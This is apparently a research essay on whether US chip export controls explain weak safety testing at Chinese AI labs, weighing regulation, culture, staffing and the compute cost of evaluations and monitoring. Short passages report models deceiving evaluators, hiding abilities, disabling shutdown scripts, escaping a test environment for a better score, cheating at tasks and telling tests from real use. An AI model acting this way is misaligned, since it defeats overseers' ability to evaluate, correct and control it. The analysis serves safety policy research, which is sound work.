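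Graylin's conference report seems to contradict the opinion piece he co-wrote. In the report, he finds that openness is "driven more by commercial than political considerations", and lab leaders told him the government was not pressing them to close their models. But a commercial motive is compatible with a chip shortage, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers has a commercial reason to let others serve them.

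Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave a different commercial reason. Kotasthane and colleagues quote him saying in March 2024 that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational, but that laggards might do it. By August 2025 Moonshot had published K2, and Yang described the choice as a mixture of belief and market strategy that could help the company find customers. If a lab publishes because it trails its rivals, the controls contribute to openness to the extent that they keep the lab behind, though they are only one of several things holding it back.

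Kotasthane and colleagues reject the idea that chip scarcity drives openness. They argue that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity for running models, but that is hard to reconcile with Zhipu and Moonshot turning customers away. They also argue that if scarcity were the cause, the companies with the most chips would keep their models closed. Instead, Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, has published the most models, and Meta published its weights while facing no chip controls.

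The number of models a company publishes is a poor guide to what it does with its best ones, though. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud in spring 2026, and that Tencent and Baidu kept their flagship language models closed. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have fewer chips, published the weights of their flagships. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if a shortage of chips encouraged openness. But the big platforms can also sell closed models through their cloud services and popular apps, which could produce the same pattern. Zhipu, which is short of chips and has no large cloud business, closed GLM-5-Turbo at about the same time. ChinaTalk attributes the shift to the labs' need for money.

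Another argument against the controls as the cause is that Chinese openness predates them. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and wrote part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, argues that China embraced open innovation before large language models arrived. But she traces this partly to American pressure since 2018, starting with sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. On her account, openness might well have spread without the 2022 chip controls, but perhaps not without the earlier restrictions. The American policy of containment would then be a confounder, because it both encouraged openness and led to the chip controls.

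Official support goes back slightly further, to China's national AI plan of 2017, but praising open-source software is very different from persuading a company to give away its best model. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the government has mostly provided favourable conditions for open models rather than direct subsidies. Baidu's chief executive still prominently defended closed models long after 2017. Baidu released Ernie 4.5 as an open model in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success, but later kept Ernie 5.0 closed. It seems to have been responding to its rivals and its need for revenue.

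Some people at the labs would publish weights even if it made little commercial sense. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source more a cultural behaviour than a commercial one. Liu wrote that he chose DeepSeek because he wants everyone to have cheap access to the most advanced AI. White found that labs treated open release as the default and used it to recruit staff and earn credibility. An engineer at one lab told him that the commercial team was quietly objecting to how much the lab gave away.

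Dates don't separate these motives, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the chip controls began and nearly the whole history of Chinese chatbots falls after both. Luong reports that the cumulative number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number grew from 213 to 622. Chip scarcity could explain the faster Chinese growth, but so could a late start, state support or the example of DeepSeek. Luong calls it an open question whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation to necessity.

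The chip controls probably explain part of the openness of the start-ups and less of the openness of the big platforms. A study of the start-ups should therefore estimate the effect of the controls both with and without adjusting for openness. If the controls caused some of the increase in publishing, and nothing else biases the comparison, the true total effect lies between the two estimates, which were 4 and 12 points in the invented example. Loosening the controls might not reverse the effect, because labs that began publishing because they lacked chips may now have other reasons to continue.

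Alibaba's releases make it possible to study the effect of openness while holding chip supply constant. The company published the weights of Qwen3.6-27B within weeks of launching the closed Qwen3.6-Plus. If publishing weights weakens safety work, Alibaba should have done more safety work on the closed model. It might have done so anyway because the closed model is more capable, so the comparison would need to account for capability.

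The Chinese government may create another test by making labs keep their best models closed. If the labs' chip supply stayed the same, researchers could see whether they then started to monitor misuse and test their models more thoroughly. According to a Financial Times report that Kotasthane and colleagues cite, regulators have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese models freely. Webster argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

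## The argument from regulation, culture and talent

The Chinese government decided early what chatbots may tell the public, so Chinese labs already do a good deal of testing, much of it for illegal or politically sensitive answers. They may test little beyond what officials require, in which case more chips would not lead to more dangerous-capability evaluations. Or lab leaders may not take catastrophic risk very seriously, or may be unable to hire enough specialists to look for it.

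### What a lab must do before it launches

Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes the country's AI policy as a set of layers, from binding regulation to voluntary standards. The main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Before a company opens a service that could sway public opinion in China, it must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. These duties apply to public services, so a lab that only trains a model or uses it internally doesn't have to meet them.

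The assessment is mostly about content security, the state's aim of keeping AI output within its rules on prohibited and politically sensitive material. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the details in 2024 in its Basic Security Requirements, which became a national standard a year later. The committee lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and violations of privacy. A lab has to:

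- write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, have people check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and find at least 90 per cent acceptable;
- write at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse and 500 that it ought to answer, and show that it refuses at least 95 per cent of the former and at most 5 per cent of the latter;
- have people read at least 4,000 pieces of its training data and find at least 96 per cent acceptable.

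Since September 2025, companies have also had to label what their models generate, with a visible notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

None of these duties depends on a model's capability or training compute, whereas European law puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. TC260's 2024 requirements tell labs to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but they set no tests or pass marks for these risks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, concluded in October 2026 that a Chinese lab can obey every rule without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of imagined futures, includes one in which Beijing starts checking models for hacking ability as well as for unacceptable political output, which implies that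 it doesn't yet check for hacking ability.

### What the 2026 framework adds

TC260's guidance covers these dangers at much greater length. The committee published version 3.0 of its safety governance framework on 14 September 2026, after drafting it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or disable the script meant to shut them down. It also cites industry reports of models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems elsewhere to get a better score.

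Much of the new material concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explains that TC260 gave agents their own category because their mistakes can now affect the physical world. TC260 also wants companies and regulators to grade a system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and to match precautions to the grade. Grading by intelligence comes close to a duty triggered by capability.

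But the framework isn't law. Wen calls it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, which gives the company a reason to measure itself first. In the state television report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (CCTV News, 2026), Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped to draft the framework, said that assessment would combine companies' own tests, third-party checks, and re-checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China urgently needs routine professional testing of models' safeguards. His statement implies that regulators don't yet routinely get such tests done, even for the safeguards that content security depends on.

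Chinese officials have known about the more extreme risks for some time. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. An earlier version of TC260's framework also mentioned weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves without permission. Officials have been much slower to require tests for these risks than for political content.

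The chip controls may partly explain why regulation is weak. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" and lists export controls among the risks to China's AI supply chain. Officials who think American policy is already holding their labs back may not want to burden them further. After version 2.0 of the framework came out, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said that the CAC had not rushed out new binding rules and was using the annual frameworks to keep its influence. If the controls made officials more lenient, weak regulation would be a mediator between the controls and weak safety practice. But the CAC imposed its content rules in 2023, ten months after the controls began, so concern for struggling labs didn't stop it from regulating what it cared about most.

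### Required tests at labs short of chips

Zhipu and Moonshot both turned customers away in 2026 because they had too few chips. Both also run public services in China, which they could not legally have opened without the content assessment. This suggests that official requirements decide which tests a lab runs, because a lab finds the resources to meet them when officials can keep its product off the market.

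This inference is weak because the content tests need hardly any chips. The question banks described above hold about 3,000 questions. If the model uses 1,000 tokens on each, one round takes 3 million tokens, which would cost $3.60 at the price Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.5. A hundred rounds would cost $360. The human work is a bigger burden, since reading 1,000 answers and 4,000 pieces of training data at two minutes each would take one person about a month. A lab must also filter user input for as long as the service is open, though a small model can do most of that.

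The content tests therefore show that labs short of chips still assign staff to work that officials require, but the tests are much weaker evidence that those labs would set aside chips for a test that needed many of them.

People who blame scarcity can also reply that a shortage would lead labs to cut whatever is optional. In the earlier invented example, a lab with 100 units of compute used 3 for safety tests. Suppose the law requires 1 of those units and the lab chose to use the other 2. If the controls take away 10 units, the lab will still run the required tests but may drop all the optional ones. An outsider would see a lab that passes every official test but runs no dangerous-capability evaluations, and might well blame weak rules. But the lab would have kept the optional tests if it had kept its chips, or if the law had required them, so weak rules and scarce chips can both be causes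 of the same missing test.

All this assumes that the lab would have run optional tests. Leading American labs began dangerous-capability evaluations before any law required them, so the lack of a legal duty can't fully explain weak safety practice at Chinese labs. The American labs had more chips than their Chinese rivals, but they also had different founders and staff.

### How a new rule could test the explanation

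Researchers can record how many days each lab takes to comply with a new rule. If demand is what matters, labs with few chips should comply about as fast as ByteDance or Alibaba. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes one candidate, the 2026 ban on AI partners for minors. Fast compliance with that ban would show that labs respond to officials, but it wouldn't show whether having few chips affects safety practice, because checking a user's age takes very little computing power.

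A rule that required long tests of agents would be more informative about the effect of compute scarcity, because running an agent through thousands of long tasks uses far more compute than asking a chatbot 3,000 questions. Concordia AI also describes a Chinese report that proposes eight new standards for agents, six of them for the next one or two years, with security testing among the subjects. Scarcity would look like a minor obstacle if Moonshot met such a standard as quickly and as fully as Alibaba, and a more serious one if Moonshot asked for more time or cut its research to pass.

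New legislation may provide a stronger test. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. Chinese experts had already published draft AI laws by October, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. If the final law requires dangerous-capability evaluations above some capability threshold, and Chinese labs start running them with no more chips than before, then the main obstacle was the lack of a legal duty. Even so, the labs might have run the evaluations without a law if they had always had plenty of chips.

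Two things could distort the comparison. Labs that see a law coming may start complying early, so researchers should measure from the first public draft, not the day the law takes effect. Companies also help write Chinese standards, as they did with the framework. If a standard only requires what labs already do, they will comply immediately, but this won't show that the standard changed their practice.

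### What officials and founders say about risk

The cultural explanation is that Chinese labs neglect frontier risks (the dangers of the most capable models) because the people in charge don't find them convincing. But some prominent people in China do worry about these risks. The Carnegie Endowment traces the country's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. The association's leading figures now include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

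Official opinion is divided. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a major state think tank, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 safety report, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". The ministry may have dismissed the American proposal for diplomatic reasons, and other officials may still worry about the same risk.

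SemiAnalysis's review of 102 texts by scientists, legal scholars and officials covers a wide range of Chinese opinion, but it is limited as evidence of lab practice because none of these writers decides when a lab releases a model. A law professor may write with alarm about runaway AI without a lab's product manager ever reading it.

The founders' statements are more relevant, but there are fewer of them. Tang Jie of Zhipu has been the most outspoken about safety. Inferential Gap notes that he has referred to American labs delaying their models, and to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The best-known remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, are about chips, openness and customers. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who wrote about the arms race, worries that a few companies will keep the best AI for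 themselves. Zhang reports that he wrote that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. Someone with that fear could sincerely believe that publishing a model's weights is the safe thing to do.

However, founders' statements are a poor guide to what their labs do. Tang has shown interest in safety, but Zhipu apparently left the subject out of its report on GLM-4.5. Yang has said much less about AI's dangers, yet Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. DeepSeek's founder rarely appears in public, but the lab has worked on agents that cheat at their tasks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter.

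Better evidence for the cultural explanation comes from safety measures that need almost no chips. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by the summer of 2025. DeepSeek also did not join the second round of a separate set of Chinese commitments. A lab short of chips could object that a framework would commit it to tests it doesn't have the chips to run, but it could still publish a modest one that identifies the risks and who has the power to stop a release.

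Compliance with the Seoul commitments was also patchy outside China, so the cause is probably not specifically Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to three companies, DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from France. Neglect of safety may reflect the culture of particular companies rather than of countries.

Culture can also become a label for whatever chips and rules fail to explain. To test its effect fairly, researchers would have to measure it in advance, for instance by scoring how each founder talks about frontier risk and then checking whether the scores predict the next year's testing. They could also look at labs that get a new chief executive or head of safety while their chips and legal duties stay the same. If testing changes soon afterwards, the attitudes of those in charge matter, but they matter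 less if it changes only after the lab gets more chips.

### Too few people, or too few chips

Outsiders don't know how many people work on safety at the Chinese labs. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, ByteDance set up a new safety department in the autumn of 2026, but it may only regroup existing employees. Zhipu has 981 permanent employees, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of its safety team. If one in fifty worked on safety, which is an arbitrary guess, the team would have about 20 people, and they would probably spend part of their time on content security.

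China's overall supply of researchers is easier to see, and it has grown quickly. Chinese groups published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by the middle of 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which draws on a Concordia AI database. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. He found that Chinese papers closely resembled Western ones. He also found that one big Chinese technology company runs an agent that reads American discussion of AI safety every day and reports on it, so ignorance of the subject is clearly not the problem there.

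More papers don't necessarily mean more staff for the labs. Many authors work at universities, and publishing a paper on deception is different from testing a model before a release deadline. Dangerous-capability evaluations also need experts from outside AI research, such as virologists who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon. The reviewers a lab hires for content security aren't trained to make that judgment.

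A shortage of staff could look like a shortage of chips, because either would leave tests undone. A chip shortage could also cause a staff shortage. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, so a lab with few chips may struggle to hire them, and its engineers may be busy adapting software to Huawei's hardware. In that case, staffing would be another mediator of the controls' effect.

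Still, the two shortages should leave different traces, and so should a simple lack of interest:

| What to observe | Too few specialists | Too few chips | No demand for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements for safety staff | Many, open for months | Some, but staff wait for computing time | Few |
| Tests that go missing | Those that need expert judgement | Long automated runs | Whatever officials and customers don't ask for |
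| After a big delivery of chips | Little change | More testing | Little change |
| After a new legal duty | Late compliance and a rush to hire | Compliance at the expense of research or customers | Quick compliance |

A shortage of chips is the explanation that least fits what the labs have reported so far. The hacking tests that Zhipu and Moonshot ran can use a lot of computing power, because the model has to work through long tasks, but a program can mark the results. Tests for help with biological weapons rely more on scarce experts, so a shortage of people could explain why a lab would run hacking tests but not biological ones. A lack of demand could explain this just as well, since companies that sell coding tools have customers who care about hacking and probably none who ask about viruses.

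Job advertisements could help to separate these two possibilities. A researcher could count how many of the postings that Epoch AI has already collected are for safety work, how many of those ask for biology or security expertise rather than content review, and how long they stay open. If a lab has never advertised for a biosecurity specialist, a shortage of candidates doesn't explain why it has none.

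## How much computing power the missing safety work would need

A lab short of chips would probably first drop the safety work that needs the most compute, so the chip-shortage explanation depends on how much compute each kind of work needs. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from least compute to most.

| Safety work | Main input | What the compute bill depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework, a whistleblower policy or existing test results | Managers' time | Almost nothing |
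| Human trials | Volunteers and experts | Almost nothing |
| Harm benchmarks | Ready-made questions | Number of questions |
| Filtering training data | Compute and engineers | Amount of text |
| Agent-based dangerous-capability evaluations | Compute and engineers | Number and length of runs |
| Always-on safeguards | Compute | Customer traffic |
| Alignment research | Compute and researchers | How much the lab chooses to do |

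A harm benchmark is a fixed list of questions used to check whether a model gives dangerous answers. In an agent-based evaluation, the model works through a long task by itself, such as breaking into a practice computer network. A human trial compares volunteers who attempt a difficult task with the model's help to volunteers who attempt it without. If scarce chips are the main cause of weak safety practice, Chinese labs should do about as much of the safety work in the top rows of the table as American labs do, and much less of the work in the bottom rows.

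### Working out the cost of a test

For each token of text, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter (a parameter that it uses for that token). The cost of a test as a share of training is then:

share = (test tokens × operations per token) ÷ training operations

A model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Testing it on 10,000 agent tasks of 1 million tokens each would take 10¹⁰ tokens, or 2 × 10²¹ operations. If training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which European law adds extra duties, the tests would add 0.02 per cent to the computing used for training.

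A larger model would barely change this figure, because both training and testing would take more computing power. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as ordinary use, since it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. If the lab processes each piece of training text once, the model's size cancels out and the formula becomes test tokens ÷ (3 × training tokens). In the example, the lab trains on about 17 trillion tokens and tests on 10 billion.

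Long tasks are a bigger complication, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. An agent that takes 200 steps and adds 5,000 tokens at each one produces 1 million new tokens, but the model processes about 100 million in total if it has to reread the whole history each time. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the rereading. *Proof of Time* (2026) reports that raising agents' message limit from 15 to 30 often more than doubled the tokens they used.

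Companies avoid most of this computation by storing the results of processing earlier text. Anthropic charged $5 per million new input tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.50 per million stored ones, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). If prices are a fair guide to compute, rereading stored text takes about a tenth as much compute as processing new text. A lab can also have the agent summarise its older work to limit what it rereads to, say, 100,000 tokens.

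| Change to the example | Tests as a share of training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| Training takes 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵ | 0.2% |
| The lab repeats every test 30 times during development | 0.6% |
| The agent rereads everything, with nothing stored | 2% |
| The agent rereads everything from storage | 0.2% |
| The agent rereads at most 100,000 tokens from storage | 0.06% |

The effects of these changes multiply. Thirty rounds of tests in which the agent rereads everything from storage would use 6 to 7 per cent as much compute as the final training run, enough for any manager to notice. However, few labs would need to repeat every test at full length. The final training run was also only 12 to 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at Zhipu and MiniMax, so these figures would be four to eight times smaller as a share of all their research compute.

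### What testers have paid

Hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provide a check on the example. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also gave each model ten attempts at the 32-step attack on a company network that Kimi K3 later completed once in ten attempts, with at most 100 million tokens per attempt. In total, the tests used at most 1.9 billion tokens per model, about a fifth of the number in the example.

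At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, so ten runs would cost about $460 and $12. AISI ran both models on other companies' servers, so its own costs may have differed. The same run on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. That is far less than the $5 per million Anthropic charged for new input to Opus 4.7, which suggests that most of the tokens were earlier text reread at a lower price.

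Newer models need longer tests, however. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allow. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 96 tasks in AISI's full set would cost about $4,800. They would use at most 24 billion tokens, or 0.05 per cent of the training run in the example.

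A lab short of compute might therefore still run a hacking test but stop it too early. AISI warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. A compute shortage could therefore make a dangerous model look safe even if the lab ran every test. Outsiders could check for this if labs published their token limits, but not all testers do.

Tests of other abilities cost similar amounts:

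- Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run.
- *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, took about 1,000 runs per model. It puts the cost at $350 for four Chinese models together: Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Doubao-Seed-1.8.
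- *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one pass through a software-engineering benchmark cost from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. Dozens of passes during development could cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a university group but little for a company that spends more than $100 million a year on research compute.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used a different method to reach his estimate of a thousandth of training costs. He estimated the yearly budgets of two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, then allowed $25 million because a big company would pay higher salaries. He compared that with the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. People at AI labs thought the full burden would be ten times higher, about 1 per cent.

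The fraction would be larger for small labs. The $25 million equals about 7 per cent of Zhipu's R&D compute spending in 2025 and 13 per cent of MiniMax's, if the part-year figures given earlier held for the whole year. But the $25 million is an organisation's whole budget, including salaries, so a small lab that couldn't afford it would be short of money or staff as much as chips.

Filtering the training data also takes little computing power, and it suits labs that publish their weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats before training a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword search cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents, and a small classifier checked the rest. The classifier used about 0.83 per cent as many operations as training, and the filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. The computing power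 needed for filtering depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model, so the share would be about 0.06 per cent for the example model with 100 billion active parameters.

The filtered models still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier methods failed after a few dozen steps of such training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

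The computing power used for ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is hard to measure because labs mix it with other training. As a rough estimate, training the example model on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would use 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0006 per cent of the original training run. Even a hundred passes would use only 0.06 per cent. Some methods need much more computing power, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues left one out of their comparison.

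### Safeguards that run for every customer

Unlike a test, a safeguard that checks customers' conversations uses compute for as long as people use the model. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one small model to check what users asked and another to check the answers. It increased the compute needed to serve customers by an estimated 23.7 per cent, based on 1,000 real conversations.

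A year later Anthropic had cut the extra compute to about 1 per cent, according to its *next generation constitutional classifiers*. The new system's first check is a simple calculation on signals that the main model already produces, so it adds almost no compute. A classifier that uses more compute then examines only the conversations that the first check flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in enough detail that a Chinese lab could try to copy it. Copying it well would take skilled engineers and many testers, since Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its systems.

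Other safeguards still need a lot of compute. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to compute. OpenAI also watches for misbehaviour whenever its Astra models use tools for customers, which uses significant compute, according to *Exstill* (2026).

A lab whose chips can serve 100 customers without monitoring could serve 99 if monitoring added 1 per cent to its computing, but only 83 if it added 20 per cent. Zhipu and Moonshot have both turned customers away, so they would lose those sales. Zhipu's cost of sales was 702 million yuan in the first half of 2026, mostly for computing, so a 20 per cent overhead could have added up to 140 million yuan.

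The scarcity argument is most convincing for always-on monitoring. Outsiders also know least about this kind of safety work, because a lab can monitor its customers without telling anyone. Chinese labs already have to filter users' input for content security, so they run at least one safeguard of this kind. Monitoring an open-weight model takes less computing power and is less useful, because it covers only the lab's own servers.

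### Research that can use any amount of compute

Alignment research is work on making models reliably do what their developers intend. There is no natural upper limit on the compute it could use. For example, finding every concept that a large model represents internally might take more compute than training the model did. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence.

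Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they divide their compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The estimate covers only that week and depends on what the company counts as safety work.

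Six per cent is a lot of compute at Anthropic's scale. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculates for Epoch AI that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went on research and development, safety work at six per cent would have taken about $300 million in three months. Zhipu spent $183 million on all its R&D compute in the first half of 2025.

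No Chinese start-up could match the scale of Anthropic's alignment research, and the chip controls are probably one reason. But 6 per cent of Zhipu's R&D compute would have cost $11 million in those six months, enough to pay for a good deal of alignment work on smaller models. A shortage of compute can therefore explain why a research programme is small, but not why there isn't one.

### What Chinese labs leave out

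SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine developers listed earlier released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had them by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. Many of these releases were probably small variants that a lab would have little reason to test separately, and labs may have tested others privately.

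Private testing doesn't explain the missing publications, though, because publishing takes little computing power and should survive a chip shortage. Any lab that runs a public chatbot in China already has results from its content-security tests and could publish a summary without using any AI chips. A lab might still withhold the results to hide where its chips came from.

Safety frameworks are missing too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The Chinese companies that promised frameworks in Seoul had published none by summer 2025. Writing one takes a few people a few weeks.

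The labs do, however, report some tests from the half of the table that needs more compute. Zhipu published scores on two hacking benchmarks, and Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits. If compute were the main obstacle, these long agent tasks should have been among the first tests the labs dropped. Instead, some labs run them without publishing a framework, the opposite of what we would expect from a compute shortage.

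Outside organisations also offer to do some of the work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI tests leading models and reports on them quarterly. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control was not.

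Chips matter most for monitoring and alignment research, but the evidence there is weakest because nobody outside the labs knows how much compute they use for either. A chip shortage may well have reduced both, but it is a poor explanation for the missing safety frameworks, unpublished results and lack of harm benchmarks.

### Chips free that week

The best reply is that annual averages are misleading, because a lab needs spare chips for tests in the weeks before a launch, when it may be using all its chips to finish training and serve existing customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic, citing a company filing which states that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. Even so, Anthropic reports using 6 per cent of its research compute for safety work.

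Gan also offers a reason why giving the same small share of compute to safety work could hurt a lab with fewer chips more. In Gan's model of how a lab divides its compute, the value of the service to customers rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so each extra chip adds less value than the last. A lab with a tenth as many chips serving customers therefore loses about three times as much value for each chip it moves to safety work. Gan modelled a single lab under a regulator, so the comparison between labs is an extrapolation.

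But the tests need few chips even if they must finish within a week. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at a tenth of that speed during a test, the 10,000 agent runs in the example need 33 H100s for a week, or about 360 if the agent rereads everything from storage. A lab could free that many by delaying a few experiments, unless it was doing all its testing at the last moment and on a much larger scale.

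If labs were short of chips only around launch, they could test their models a few weeks later. In SemiAnalysis's count, only 22 of the 857 releases gained published safety results after launch, which suggests that labs rarely test late, or at least rarely publish the results. Late testing would be easier for open-weight models, because a lab could rent time on any server that runs them.

A shortage of engineers is a better reply, because it doesn't go away after a launch. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. Running the tests one after another could take weeks, and running them in parallel meant managing hundreds of virtual machines. People also have to check the records of the runs. Kapoor and colleagues did this with help from a language model and found that some agents had looked up the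 answers online.

Building a good test can take much longer than running it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Experts spent five months building it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack cost about $50 in compute, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). Bengio and colleagues point out that testing is also getting harder to do well, because models have become better at telling a test from real use.

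A lab with 981 permanent employees that releases a new model every two months might not have anyone free to do this work, whether because of the chip controls or because it is in a hurry. But a shortage of engineers doesn't explain a missing safety framework, which managers could write.

A Chinese lab could help settle the question by recording the chip-hours and staff-hours it spends on safety work for one release, along with any tests it postponed and why. A company can publish part of such a record without giving away its research, as Anthropic did with its one-week figure.

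## Comparing practice before and after chip rules changed

Outsiders without access to the labs' internal records can still compare safety practice before and after chip rules changed. The United States has tightened and loosened its rules several times since 2022. If scarce chips weaken safety practice, Chinese labs should do less safety testing after their supply shrinks and more after it recovers, while testing at labs elsewhere stays the same. But China's chip supply has seldom changed on the same day as the rules.

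### What each rule change did to supply

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's chip supply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Small at first, because Nvidia sold China modified versions, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | US restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia replaced them with the much weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | Legal sales stopped, but Chinese firms kept the chips they had already bought |
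| July 2025 | US lets H20 sales resume | Small, because Beijing restricted imports |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | US allows some H200 sales | Chinese customs blocked the first shipments, and a few firms had about 10,000 chips each by November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Nvidia halts licensed sales to China, and the US restricts offshore compute | Labs began to lose chips abroad, with a grace period until February 2027 |

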